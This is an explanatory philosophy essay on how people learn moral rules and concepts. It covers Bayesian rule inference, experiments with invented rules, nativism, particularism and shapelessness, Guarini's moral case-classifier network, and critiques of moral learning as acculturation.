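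The calculation assumes that the teacher's examples are a random sample of everything the rule forbids. But a teacher may notice a torn picture more readily than a bystander. If she would have overlooked bystanders anyway, her silence about them is not evidence that standing by is allowed, and the narrow rule loses its advantage. Whether the girl's inference is reasonable therefore depends on what she can assume about her teacher.

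### Experiments with invented rules

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), proposed that people infer moral rules from examples, as an alternative to explanations based on emotion or an innate moral grammar. *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants saw examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule by causing an outcome. Participants applied the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to someone who failed to prevent an outcome.

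A single example was enough, which is a problem for the size principle because, in the nursery, one example would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. People seem to expect rules to be about acts before they see much evidence. Nativists could say this expectation is innate. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, argue that it is an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules in general are like. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles, each containing only one colour, can draw a blue marble from a new bag and infer that the rest are blue. Similarly, a child who has learned many rules about acts can expect the next one to be about acts too.

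They tested this in three studies. In the first, some participants learned three rules against producing an outcome, and others learned three rules against allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing its outcome. In the second study, three rules against allowing an outcome had more effect than one. In the third, people who had read examples of laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. These results show that experience can change the expectation, but not that the expectation originally came from experience, because people might also be able to revise an innate one.

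Experiments on who a rule covers allow a more precise test. Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight an island inhabited by two groups of cartoon creatures, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video highlighted four ribbon-wearers from one group as rule-breakers. If that group made up a fifth of the islanders, a rule for the group alone would cover a fifth as many individuals as a rule for everyone, so each example favours the narrow rule by 5 to 1, and four examples favour it by 625 to 1.

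The table shows how often people applied the rule to ribbon-wearers in the other group, compared with the predictions for a learner who starts with no preference. The researchers tested children only on the smallest and largest groups.

| Size of the group with the known rule-breakers | Predicted | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of islanders | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% of islanders | 6% | 39% | – |
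| 80% of islanders | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults moved in the predicted direction, so they weren't simply assuming, as some psychologists believe people do, that every group has its own rules. But they applied the rule to the other group much more readily than the formula implies. Five- and six-year-olds showed no effect of group size. In two-thirds of their answers, they applied the rule to the other group even when the rule-breakers came from a small minority. Seven- and eight-year-olds responded more like adults.

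Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a bias towards inclusive rules, which may be another overhypothesis. This is plausible, and it would support Railton's account, because young children would then expect rules to be general. But the team inferred the bias from the gap between predicted and actual results, so the bias needs a separate test. The experiment also used a rule about ribbons, and children might treat a rule about hitting differently.

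Learners also have to decide about acts that no rule mentions. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told 80 adults about mice on a farm with four barns and exactly two rules. Half read that mice must not visit the red barn or the yellow barn, and they rated visiting the green barn as permissible, at 5.74 out of 6. The other half read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and they rated visiting the green barn at 1.93. Both inferences make sense if a teacher gives the most informative rules she can, because listing what is forbidden then implies that the rest is allowed, and listing what is allowed implies that the rest is forbidden.

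Children between four and six showed a similar pattern, though less clearly. When the mice were not allowed in two barns, 25 of 35 children said that the green barn was okay. When the mice were allowed in two barns, 23 of 34 said that the green barn was not okay. Children differed from adults when the rules said that mice *had* to visit two barns: 23 of 33 children said that going to the green barn was not okay, while adults tended to think it was not forbidden.

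An earlier study, *Unspoken Rules* (2018), found that adults who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to assume that anything else was allowed, but were less likely to do so if the act might cause harm. Harm apparently matters to them even without a rule against it, which fits Railton's list better than it fits a purely statistical account of rules.

Nichols also tries to explain why people regard some rules as universal. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, he and Ayars report that people use consensus as evidence that a moral claim is universally true. Widespread disagreement suggests that a claim is true only relative to some place or standard. In an example that May recounts, Nichols compares this reasoning to that of an Australian child who thinks July is always a winter month until she sees films in which it falls in summer. But the absence of disagreement may be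 weak evidence that a claim is universally true. A child in a town where everyone accepts slavery could reason this way and conclude that slavery is permissible everywhere.

### Is some of it innate?

Nichols developed his account in reply to nativists, who think much of morality is innate. Their main argument comes from Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument about language, which says that children hear too few sentences, with too many errors, to work out their language's grammar unless they already know something about what grammars are like. John Mikhail, a legal scholar who also worked on the barn experiments, makes a similar case for morality. He describes a moral grammar as "a complex and largely unconscious system of moral rules, concepts, and principles" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Elements of Moral Cognition*).

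Someone who accepts Switch and condemns Footbridge appears to be following the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as worse when it is a means than when it is a side effect. To apply it, she has to identify the agent's goal, separate means from side effects and recognise a push as an assault. Because few parents have explained any of this to a child, Mikhail concludes that children must begin with such principles or something close to them.

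Nichols replies that the stimulus is not so poor. Given the right candidate rules, a few corrections are enough to favour a narrow rule about intentional acts, and overhypotheses make later rules easier to learn. This shows that nobody can infer that a rule is innate simply from the small number of examples. Nativists can fairly object that Nichols mostly shows that learning such principles from experience is possible, when their claim is that it is improbable. They can also object that the rules he considers are fairly simple. In ordinary moral judgement, people also consider self-defence, provocation, duress, honest mistakes and unreasonable risks. Experiments with ribbons and barns provide very little evidence about whether children could infer rules covering all of these from the corrections they hear.

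The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Nichols accepts that his account takes concepts such as agent, intention, cause and wrong for granted, and his handbook chapter, *Moral Learning*, also found limits in statistical accounts. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare their own model to a theory of language in which children have innate principles and learn only the settings that suit their community. Their six principles could be the innate part, though they leave open whether the principles come from evolution, culture or a more general form of reasoning. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further than Nichols and argues that even the mental processes people use to grasp rules are products of culture, which each generation has to recreate in the next.

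### What the models build in

Neither model quite provides the learner Railton wants, who relies on general-purpose abilities and whose learning favours no normative theory. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat the inclination to give other people's welfare some weight as part of a universal human core that nobody has to learn. They therefore build Railton's sixth criterion, non-instrumental concern with harm and benefit, into their model, so it can't explain how a child comes to meet that criterion. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists all accept the criterion, so assuming it hardly favours any of them.

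The way the model combines everyone's welfare is less neutral. It adds up gains and losses in a single currency, and utilitarianism is one possible setting of the weights, with everyone counting equally. To include rules against certain acts, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest changing a person's basic utility to

welfare − δ × how badly the act breaks a rule

where δ (delta) measures how much the person cares about such rules. If δ is 20 and a lie counts as 1, she will lie whenever doing so produces more than 20 extra units of utility. A Kantian will object that this puts a price on lying, when the point of the duty was that it had none. A virtue ethicist may say that an honest person doesn't weigh up every profitable lie in the first place. Both could still use the model to describe how people in fact trade off interests, as long as nobody treats it as a description of good moral thinking.

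The model also has no standard for ranking one set of weights above another. A learner achieves alignment when her principles match her feelings and the values of people she cares about. Martin achieves it by extending his concern to gay people, but a crime victim who comes to hate a whole group can also achieve it by narrowing her concern. To call Martin's change moral learning and the victim's a loss, we have to add something like Railton's criteria.

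Nichols's learner needs a set of candidate rules. A girl who considers only "don't hit free people" and "don't hit anyone" might reach the better of the two, but she could not conclude that nobody should own people. However many candidates a learner has, she must favour some over others from the start in order to generalise. Partington and colleagues point out that if she gave every logically possible rule the same initial probability, the size principle would make a rule that covers only the examples she has seen the most probable. She would then learn nothing about new cases.

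The size principle tends to favour rules about what people do rather than what they allow, and about what they intend rather than what they foresee. Utilitarians reject both distinctions as basic principles, while many Kantians accept them. But the size principle also favours rules that protect only one's own group if all the examples come from that group, which conflicts with Railton's first criterion. So it doesn't consistently favour any one theory.

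Nichols calls such learning rational, meaning that the learner draws reasonable conclusions from her evidence. As May objects, that evidence is mostly what other people treat as a violation, which may be a poor guide to what is wrong. Suppose officers punish a recruit for hitting other soldiers but never for hitting prisoners. By the size principle, he should infer that the rule protects only soldiers. He will have reasoned well and identified the army's rule correctly, but he will not have learned that beating prisoners is morally permissible. Even if a researcher modelled him as starting with "hit nobody" and "hit no soldiers" equally likely, the officers' behaviour would still determine which rule he learned.

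## Recognising a moral consideration in a new case

Nichols's learner begins with a list of candidate rules, and Kleiman-Weiner's learner begins with information about who is related to whom. In both models, the researchers decided in advance which features of a situation the learner will use. People have to find those features for themselves. Someone may know that it is wrong to humiliate people and still not notice that she is about to humiliate someone.

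Suppose ten-year-old Nina promises her friend Ravi to do her impression of their classmate Leo at Ravi's birthday party. Leo stammers, and the impression mostly imitates his stammer. Nobody expected Leo to come, but he is in the room when Ravi asks for the impression. Nina can now keep her promise only by hurting him.

If Nina refuses, most adults will approve, but she might refuse because she is shy, or because her mother has forbidden impressions. To recognise what matters here, she needs three abilities, and a child can have some of them without the others:

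- She has to pick out the features that matter, such as the promise and Leo's presence, from all those that don't, such as the colour of the balloons. Tom would agree at once that the impression will hurt Leo if someone pointed it out, but he is watching Ravi and never thinks of Leo.
- She has to see which way each feature counts. The promise counts for doing the impression, and the hurt counts against it. Zoe notices Leo and thinks his being there will make the impression funnier.
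- She has to do this in cases unlike those she learned from. Thirty years later, Nina has promised a publisher a frank memoir, and one chapter would reveal her brother's drinking. Nobody is laughing, and her brother is not in the room to look hurt.

The last ability is the most puzzling, because Nina has encountered a limited number of hurtful acts and publishing a chapter doesn't look like any of them. Philosophers disagree about whether the things a moral concept covers share any feature that a learner could detect without already thinking in moral terms.

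### Do moral concepts have a shape?

A considerate person may bring soup to a sick friend or leave him alone to sleep. She may tell a widow a story about her husband or avoid mentioning him. Someone who recorded only movements and sounds would find little in common among these acts. John McDowell suggested in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) that there may be nothing to find, except that they are all considerate. His argument, which Väyrynen examines in *Shapelessness in Context*, runs roughly as follows:

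1. Two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If one impression is cruel and another is not, something else about them must differ, such as who was listening.
2. This does not guarantee that all cruel acts resemble each other in some way that we could describe without evaluative words.
3. If they don't, nobody could learn to apply "cruel" to new cases just by studying non-evaluative descriptions of old ones. A learner would have to understand the point of calling things cruel.

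Philosophers call such a concept "shapeless" because its instances form no pattern that someone outside the evaluative outlook could see. Hardly anyone disputes the first step, and the second is also correct. But together they show only that moral concepts may be shapeless, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that they are.

He also separates two claims. The first is that the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include a description of the pattern. This could be true even if there is a pattern, just as people understood the word "water" before anyone knew its chemical composition. The second is that no such pattern exists, and only this claim would prevent someone from learning the concept from non-evaluative features. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, defends the second claim as a serious possibility. Even if it is true, morality may not be special, since Väyrynen points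 out that psychological words might be shapeless too. All pains may have nothing physical in common, yet children learn the word "pain" without difficulty.

### The argument from finite learners

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who proposed moral functionalism, joined Michael Smith in arguing that there must be a pattern because people manage to learn moral concepts. Their argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) has roughly these steps:

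1. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples.
2. They then apply these words to new cases, and not at random.
3. They could not do this unless the new cases had something in common with the examples.
4. Moral judgements respond to descriptive information. We may condemn someone for breaking a promise, change our minds on learning that she broke it to save a life, and change back on learning that many more people died as a result.
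5. So the pattern is a descriptive one, and anyone who could state it would have a moral principle.

The first three steps are hard to deny. If cruel acts had nothing in common that a child's mind could respond to, she would recognise new ones no better than chance. The fourth step is also true, but it doesn't establish the fifth. A particularist, who denies that morality depends on principles, can say that the facts about the promise changed our verdict each time without falling under any general rule, and that what cruel acts share is just their cruelty.

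Jackson and his colleagues have a good answer to this. People can see and hear cruelty only through things like voices, faces and words, so a child's brain has to work from these. However, the pattern may depend partly on the child's own reactions. The main thing good jokes have in common may be that they amuse people with a sense of humour, and someone without one would struggle to predict from transcripts which new jokes would succeed. If Nina detects cruelty partly by imagining how Leo will feel, and wincing, her reaction helps her to generalise. Jackson and his colleagues are right that a pattern exists, but someone who never had the reaction might be unable to find it, which is close to McDowell's view.

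Their argument also supports the existence of a pattern only where people's judgements are orderly. People who agree about mocking a stammer may disagree about assisted suicide, and the argument doesn't imply that their shared training settles who is right.

### How context changes what counts

At most parties, making everyone laugh is a reason to do an impression. With Leo in the room, the laughter is no longer a reason in favour and may be a reason against. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, thinks any reason could change in this way. On his view, called holism, a feature that favours an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* gives two of his examples. Telling the truth is usually good, but it would be regrettable to willingly tell a Gestapo agent even the time of day. Returning something you borrowed is usually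 good, but not if you find out the lender stole it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) sets out philosophers' terms for the effects of context. An enabler allows a feature to count, as a receptive audience does for a joke. A defeater stops it from counting, as offensiveness may. An intensifier makes it count for more, as when a joke lifts an overly sombre mood, and an attenuator makes it count for less.

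A learner also has to distinguish a defeated reason from an outweighed one. If Nina's promise still counts but Leo's feelings count for more, she owes Ravi an explanation, and perhaps another impression. If Ravi had lied to get the promise out of her, the promise may never have counted, and she owes him nothing. She should refuse in both cases, so we can't tell from her verdict whether she sees the difference.

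The examples make holism plausible, but holism doesn't establish Dancy's conclusion that moral thought does not need principles, because context might affect reasons in regular ways that a principle could describe. Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when the act is consistent with duty and otherwise doesn't count at all. This view is holist but includes a principle without exceptions. Hooker goes further and argues that the distinction between reasons and enablers is unnecessary. On this approach, the real reason to tell a joke might be that it is harmlessly funny, which may count in its favour in every context.

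Dancy's critics also ask how anyone could learn to judge new cases if context could change everything. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism, but argue that a person with practical wisdom must rely, at least implicitly, on a limited set of reasons, enablers and defeaters that work in regular ways. They imagine Wanda, a newspaper columnist on morality, travelling to an alien planet. If she knew only which features tend to matter on Earth, she would not be able to judge wisely there.

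Leibowitz (2014), in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, rejects their account of practical wisdom. He prefers to think of moral wisdom as a skill that covers a wide range of cases but can fail in completely unfamiliar ones. His view describes human learners better than Wanda does. If Nina can recognise in the memoir case the consideration she learned from the party, she has learned a great deal, even if she could not advise aliens.

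Dancy himself allows that some features count for or against an action by default. Pain, for example, is bad unless something explains why it is not, and when it is bad, no further explanation is needed. A child could therefore begin with defaults and learn the exceptions as she meets them. Many particularists also accept simple rules as teaching aids. David McNaughton compares such rules to the rules of style that students follow until they can write well enough to break them.

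### Patterns that nobody can state

A learner might pick up a pattern far too complicated for anyone to state, although both sides in this debate tend to assume that a learnable pattern would give us a principle. The Bayesian learners in the previous section choose among rules. An artificial neural network instead adjusts the strengths of many connections until its answers fit its examples, and it may never represent a rule.

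In *Rules*, Churchland thinks that people acquire morality in much the same way. Experience tunes the connections between neurons until similar situations produce similar activity. This gives the brain a stock of prototypes, or typical cases, and a person understands a new situation by matching it to the closest one. If a schoolgirl sees Johnny slip a banana out of the bag next to Michael, she matches the scene to theft. She then immediately expects that Michael will be upset and that a fight may follow. She may be wrong, because Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier.

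Churchland describes an aunt who lost all use of language after a stroke. She could no longer understand a rule, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. He takes this as evidence that moral competence does not consist of rules. But she had learned her morality before the stroke, when she could understand rules, so her case is better evidence of how people use moral knowledge than of how they acquire it. People can also follow rules they can't state. For example, most people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why.

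Dancy used the same idea to answer Jackson and his colleagues. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he argues that people could acquire moral concepts from examples that don't share the kind of similarity only a believer in principles could accept. He cites neural networks and research on prototypes. Flying, for example, is typical of birds but doesn't define them, since emus don't fly and wasps do. Nancy Salay objected that a network's connections settle during training only if the examples contain some pattern. Networks therefore don't refute the claim that morality has a pattern, though they make it easier to believe that the pattern is not a rule.

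The philosopher Marcello Guarini explored the suggestion with a small network called the Moral Case Classifier. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with various motives and consequences. The network takes in one phrase at a time and classifies the act as permissible or impermissible. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on another 267.

Some of these resemble an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. Kidnappers connect you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman who is pregnant because of rape may end the pregnancy. Some critics reply that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, while abortion kills. Guarini trained the network to draw this distinction, and it learned to classify allowing someone to die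 to escape an imposed burden as permissible and killing for the same purpose as impermissible.

Guarini then looked at how the network represented the cases internally. The activity of its 24 hidden units, which sit between input and output, places each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, where similar cases lie close together. Guarini had not specified which cases were similar. By his measure of distance, one case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network classified it as impermissible. Something like this might explain how a person can condemn abortion and still feel the force of Thomson's comparison.

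To explain the result, Guarini tested the features separately. The network answered "impermissible" when the input was only that Jack kills Jill, a case he had never directly trained it on. When he replaced the killing with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, it answered "permissible". He concluded that killing counts against an act and escaping a burden counts in its favour, and that the balance between them changes from the hidden units to the output.

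This is a middle position between fixed rules and Dancy's holism. If we treat the case for an act as a sum,

case for the act = Σ weight of each feature in its context

then the three views differ in how much they let context change the weights.

| View | Direction in which a feature counts | Strength | What someone must learn about a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | always the same | always the same | a single weight |
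| Guarini's weak standards | the same, apart from a short list of exceptions | varies | its direction, the exceptions, and a sense of what strengthens or weakens it |
| Dancy's holism | can reverse | varies | how it works in each kind of context |

Many particularists would also reject the sum, because they doubt that any finite formula combines reasons into a verdict. Guarini still gives context a large role. In his example, careful planning makes a bank robber's killings worse, but may make killing in a war of self-defence less bad, because it keeps the killing under control. He requires only that the list of exceptions to whether a feature usually counts for or against an act be "surveyable", meaning short enough for someone to use in reasoning. He had already used this notion in an earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, to question whether neural networks support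 Dancy's view.

The experiment doesn't settle the disagreement between Guarini and Dancy, because Guarini chose the training cases and their verdicts. If he had included a feature that counted for an action in some cases and against it in others, a similar network could probably have learned the difference. He also chose the phrases that described each case. The network learned whether "freedom from an imposed burden" counts for or against an action and applied this to new combinations of familiar phrases, but it never had to recognise a burden from the details of a situation, such as a scene in a hospital room. Language models come closer to having to do this, because they take in whole stories.

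### Learning where to look

In *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) compares recognising moral features to reading and defines moral literacy as "a basic, learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge" in judgement and action. Someone who can name and date the great operas is not musically literate if she can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi. Children pick up speech naturally through social life, but literacy takes deliberate teaching, and each culture teaches it differently.

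Herman is a Kantian, and her earlier book *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) uses this kind of training to fill a gap in Kant's theory. If Nina asks whether everyone could act on the principle "I will keep my promises", the principle passes easily because it leaves Leo out. Before she applies the test, she has to know that his humiliation belongs in any honest description of what she is about to do. Herman thinks children acquire this knowledge as "rules of moral salience", which pick out features, such as injury or deception, that call for moral attention. Nina has to consider these features before deciding what to do, but the rules don't determine her decision. Herman therefore gives experience a larger role than Kantians usually do, though she doesn't make it the source of the basic principle.

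Children learn rules of salience from their community, so the rules can be faulty. Herman accepts that some of the values people grow up with come from unjust institutions. A child in a house with servants might learn to notice every slight to a guest but never one to the maid.

Iris Murdoch thought that attention could also improve through a person's own effort. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. The mother finds her daughter-in-law noisy and childish, but behaves perfectly towards her. Because she knows she may be snobbish and jealous, she decides to look again, and gradually comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Her behaviour doesn't change, and Murdoch even supposes that the daughter-in-law may have emigrated or died, so that the mother has no new evidence. Murdoch thinks the mother has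 still made moral progress, because she now sees the younger woman justly.

A researcher who measured only choices or verdicts about acts would miss this change. But a kinder description is not always more accurate. A bully's mother may call him high-spirited because she loves him. If the daughter-in-law is still around, the mother-in-law can check her new view against what the young woman does next, as learners check any other expectation. If the daughter-in-law has died, the mother-in-law has only her memories and her knowledge of her own biases, and it is much harder to tell whether she has learned something or talked herself into the new view.

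### Is morality a skill?

These accounts make moral recognition look like a skill. In *Learning to be Moral*, Hermann (2013) argues that moral knowledge is mainly knowing how rather than knowing that, and that children gain it more through training in the right environment than by learning principles. Gilbert Ryle, who made this distinction famous, denied that virtues are skills. In a 1958 paper, he pointed out that a person can forget her Latin, but it would be absurd for her to say she had forgotten the difference between right and wrong. Ryle thought this was because knowing the difference involves caring about it, and someone who stops caring has not forgotten anything.

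Ryle is right that a skill can't be the whole of moral learning. A pianist who plays badly on purpose may still be an excellent pianist, but someone who is cruel on purpose is not an excellent moral agent. His point is less of a problem if we treat only recognition as a skill. Zoe could be very good at noticing what embarrasses people and use that skill to embarrass them. Like the psychopaths who sort offences correctly, she would need to care about others before her recognition could guide her well.

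Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus compare moral skill to chess. Beginners follow rules such as "castle early", while grandmasters see a good move without consulting rules. Children similarly start with "don't tell lies" and later learn when a lie is kind. The comparison works for the speed and flexibility of expert judgement, but chess players find out whether they have won, which gives them what Greene calls a good trainer. Moral learners often lack such feedback, so long practice may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

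### Seeing that something is wrong

If recognition can be so quick, people might literally perceive wrongness. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman imagines turning a corner and seeing some children set fire to a cat. You can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. But Harman doubts that such observations are evidence for moral facts. A passing proton helps explain why a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, but your upbringing and the burning cat seem enough to explain your reaction, whether or not the act is really wrong.

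Robert Audi argues in *Moral Perception* (2013) that we perceive wrongness by perceiving the features that make an act wrong, much as we perceive someone's anger by seeing his face and hearing his voice. Sceptics think that a very fast, habitual inference would feel the same as perception. According to Tsu's *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (2020), particularists and generalists both tend to accept moral perception but disagree about whether rules are essential to it.

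The dispute matters less for learning than it seems. A radiologist sees a tumour where a beginner sees a grey smudge, and the beginner needs the same training whether we call the radiologist's skill perception or inference. If Audi is right, a trained person's experience can justify her moral belief directly, which would help Railton explain how experience teaches anything moral. Even so, bad training would produce convincing experiences too. For example, before Martin got to know gay colleagues, he might have said that he could simply see that homosexuality was wrong.

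Perception also can't give Nina everything she needs, because she has to judge the memoir before she publishes it, when there are no effects yet to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* adds that trained perception is an unreliable guide to new practices such as surrogate motherhood, and that it may not settle conflicts. For example, a medical researcher may see that a patient needs her care and also know that time spent on him will delay a treatment for many others, and she can't decide what to do by looking harder at the patient.

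### Concepts, attention and context

Nina could use a causal/evaluative model of the kind Railton describes to predict that the impression will hurt Leo, if she includes him in the model. Railton's shared criteria don't ensure that she will, and the demand for consistency doesn't specify which similarities between cases matter.

The framework therefore needs an account of how learners acquire concepts. A child who knows only that Leo went red and left the room can apply little of that knowledge to a memoir. If she has the concept of humiliation, she can recognise it in a brother who never blushes. The account also has to include attention, since Tom has the concept but doesn't use it. It has to include sensitivity to context too, because frankness is usually a merit in a memoir, and Nina has to see why it may not be one in this chapter.

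Most normative theories can accept these additions. Kantians need them to describe an act before testing its principle, and virtue ethicists stress trained perception. Utilitarians who usually follow ordinary moral rules have to recognise when following a rule would be wrong. A utilitarian who calculated the results of every act would need the additions less, but would still have to notice who might be hurt. These theorists would train attention somewhat differently because they disagree about which features matter. For instance, someone who believes we have no special duties to family would teach Nina to look for harm to her brother, but not for disloyalty.

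## Correcting moral errors and going beyond one's community

If a child and the rest of her family all ignore slights to the maid, nobody in the family will tell her that she has overlooked something. Railton thinks moral learners can still discover errors like this. The philosopher Catherine Wilson doubts that theories of moral learning explain anything so ambitious.

### Learning or acculturation?

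Wilson's essay *The Biological Basis and Ideational Superstructure of Morality* (2000) criticises the project of naturalising moral knowledge. Campbell and Hunter (2000), in the same collection, *Moral Epistemology Naturalized*, describe this project as explaining how moral knowledge is possible by studying the natural world and our place in it. Wilson objects that most of the proposed learning mechanisms explain only "moral acculturation", which is close to socialisation. A researcher who shows how praise and blame shape a girl's conduct, and how she comes to call some acts unfair, has explained how she took on the norms that her society accepts or that the researcher prefers. To say that she gained moral knowledge, the researcher must also claim that those norms are correct, which the research doesn't show.

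Wilson does not object to this research, which she calls the weak programme. The strong programme would show how people could use observation, feeling and analysis to reach moral truths, or at least get rid of moral falsehoods. She thinks it is confused. Scientific answers become more and more precise, but she doubts that anyone will discover the exact conditions for a just war or the right level of redistributive taxation. She holds that obligations are "assumed, not discovered", and that "cruelty is wrong" is really a command not to be cruel, and commands are neither true nor false.

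Surprisingly, she also thinks it is a fact that some rules are more moral than others. On her account, a rule is more moral the more it stops the strong from taking advantage of the weak, so the Ku Klux Klan is clearly not moral, whatever its members believe about race. But no fact determines how moral anyone ought to be. A man who admits that Mother Teresa was far more moral than he is makes no mistake if he decides not to imitate her.

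Realists reject Wilson's metaethical theory about commands, but her complaint about mechanisms doesn't depend on that theory, and the complaint is right about several of them. Nichols's recruit infers whatever rule his officers enforce, and a learner who aligns her values with her mother's will copy her mother's prejudices. Stich and Chandra Sripada describe a mental mechanism that identifies the norms whose violation people in the surrounding culture typically punish, and it would work equally well in a just town and in a slave-holding one.

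The complaint is weaker against a learner who models pain directly. If a girl sees a dog cringe when her father kicks it, she can learn from the dog that kicking hurts, even if her whole village kicks dogs. Wilson could reply that anyone who calls this moral learning is applying a personal preference for caring about pain. Railton can answer that rival moral theories share this concern, so it isn't one author's preference. The girl has become more moral even by Wilson's measure, since the dog is weaker than her father, but Wilson and Railton disagree about whether she has also discovered something.

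Wilson also comments on Railton's earlier claim that discontent gradually pushes institutions into forms that suit people better. She calls the idea impressive but says it neglects opposing forces, trade-offs, and people who adapt their wishes to what they can get. Such adaptation is an especially awkward problem for a theory of learning, because a wife who has learned to want very little won't complain, so her husband gets no signal that he is treating her badly.

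### Learning from people and learning about them

According to Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, we learn *from* people when they pass on a competence they already have, and *about* them when we are only studying them. A child learns to recognise faces by looking at them, and she would learn just as well if the people she looked at couldn't recognise anyone. But she can't learn to read aloud by listening to people who can't read.

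Moral examples are harder to sort. Children in many Hindu families learn to bow to their elders. If adults explain the custom, the children learn it from them. Children could also work out who bows to whom by watching, even if the adults bowed out of habit, and this would mostly be learning about the adults rather than from them. Adults can also pass on a norm without meaning to, by smiling or frowning at what a child does. Heyes says norms "leak" out of people this way. She cites a study in which Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes recorded parents talking to their four-year-olds about a picture book. The parents were equally likely to say that people should help members of their own group and of another group. But they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why people should help their own group, a hint that moral obligations apply only within it.

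Railton's framework relies heavily on learning about people, which could take a child beyond her community. She can see that the maid is exhausted even if her parents have never noticed. But by learning from people, she can also gain knowledge that nobody could work out alone. West African children learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc, and a child who experimented by herself would probably die of cyanide poisoning before she found the method. Morality may contain similar inherited wisdom. The rule that a judge must not try her own brother's case, for example, probably draws on long experience of corrupt judges.

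Treating learning about people as good and learning from them as bad would therefore be a mistake. Competence in Heyes's sense doesn't imply that a norm is justified, so a recruit can competently learn from his officers how to mistreat prisoners. She complains that researchers on moral learning often blur the distinction between learning about people and learning from them, and that they model what children could learn without observing enough of what children actually hear and see. This seems fair, since a two-year-old who comforts a crying friend may have worked out what he feels, or may be repeating something that once pleased her parents.

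### Taking someone's word for it

The most direct way to learn from people is to believe what they say. In *toward a theory of moral learning*, Levine recalls learning as a child that he should not associate race with superiority, because people told him so. Those people had learned it from their own and others' experience, including the civil rights movement. If they knew that racism was wrong and he had reason to trust them, it is hard to deny that he came to know it too.

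It seems odd for an adult to give up meat only because a friend says that eating it is wrong. Wilson points out that scientists' agreement gives us a reason to believe them about vitamins, while agreement among ethicists has little force for most people. This may be because it is hard to tell who the moral experts are. Another explanation, which some philosophers favour, is that testimony can pass on knowledge without understanding. The new vegetarian may know that eating meat is wrong, but if she doesn't know why, she can't tell whether the same objection applies to eggs or leather. Testimony can therefore begin moral learning but doesn't complete it, since a moral learner has to recognise the considerations that make something right or wrong. It also can't correct an error that everyone shares until somebody finds it, or until people start listening to someone they have ignored.

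### Treating like cases alike

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe one way of finding an error without first knowing the correct moral theory. They call it moral consistency reasoning, and it has roughly these steps:

1. A person notices that she responds differently to two cases.
2. She looks for a difference between them that matters morally.
3. If she finds none, she must either accept the inconsistency or change one of her responses.
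4. If she decides to change one, she changes the one she finds harder to defend.

Suppose Ellen would be horrified if her neighbour killed his dog for dinner, but she eats pork every week. A friend asks what the difference is. Ellen says dogs are intelligent, and her friend points out that pigs are too. Ellen then says the dog is a pet, but realises she would object just as strongly to farming strays. She gives up pork without needing a general principle about animals, and her friend contributed as much to the reasoning as she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Campbell and Kumar's suggestion that such reasoning is well suited to handling clashes between people's quick emotional responses and their slower deliberate ones.

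Ellen could equally have become consistent by deciding that there is nothing wrong with eating dogs. Which response she gives up depends on which she finds harder to defend, and that depends on attitudes she already has. The procedure also can't detect an error that doesn't make a person's responses conflict. A slaveholder who is equally indifferent to all his slaves treats like cases alike. If he thinks race is morally relevant, he won't accept that his slaves' suffering and his children's suffering are like cases.

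There is little direct evidence that this kind of reasoning changes many minds. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) points out that Kumar and Campbell rely on three papers about the order in which people judge moral dilemmas, mostly trolley problems. In one experiment, people who first considered pushing someone in front of a trolley then rated diverting the trolley about half a point differently on a seven-point scale. They may have seen that the cases were alike, but the experiment didn't test this explanation, and psychologists have proposed others. Half a point on a trolley problem is also a much smaller change than giving up the belief that slavery is just. Small changes might add up, but only if people reasoned like this fairly often and the changes lasted. The critique found no studies that had measured either.

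### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls made a more systematic procedure famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other. She also considers her other beliefs, for instance about psychology or economics, and keeps revising until everything fits. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Unlike Ellen, who compared two cases directly, this person states her principles and tests them.

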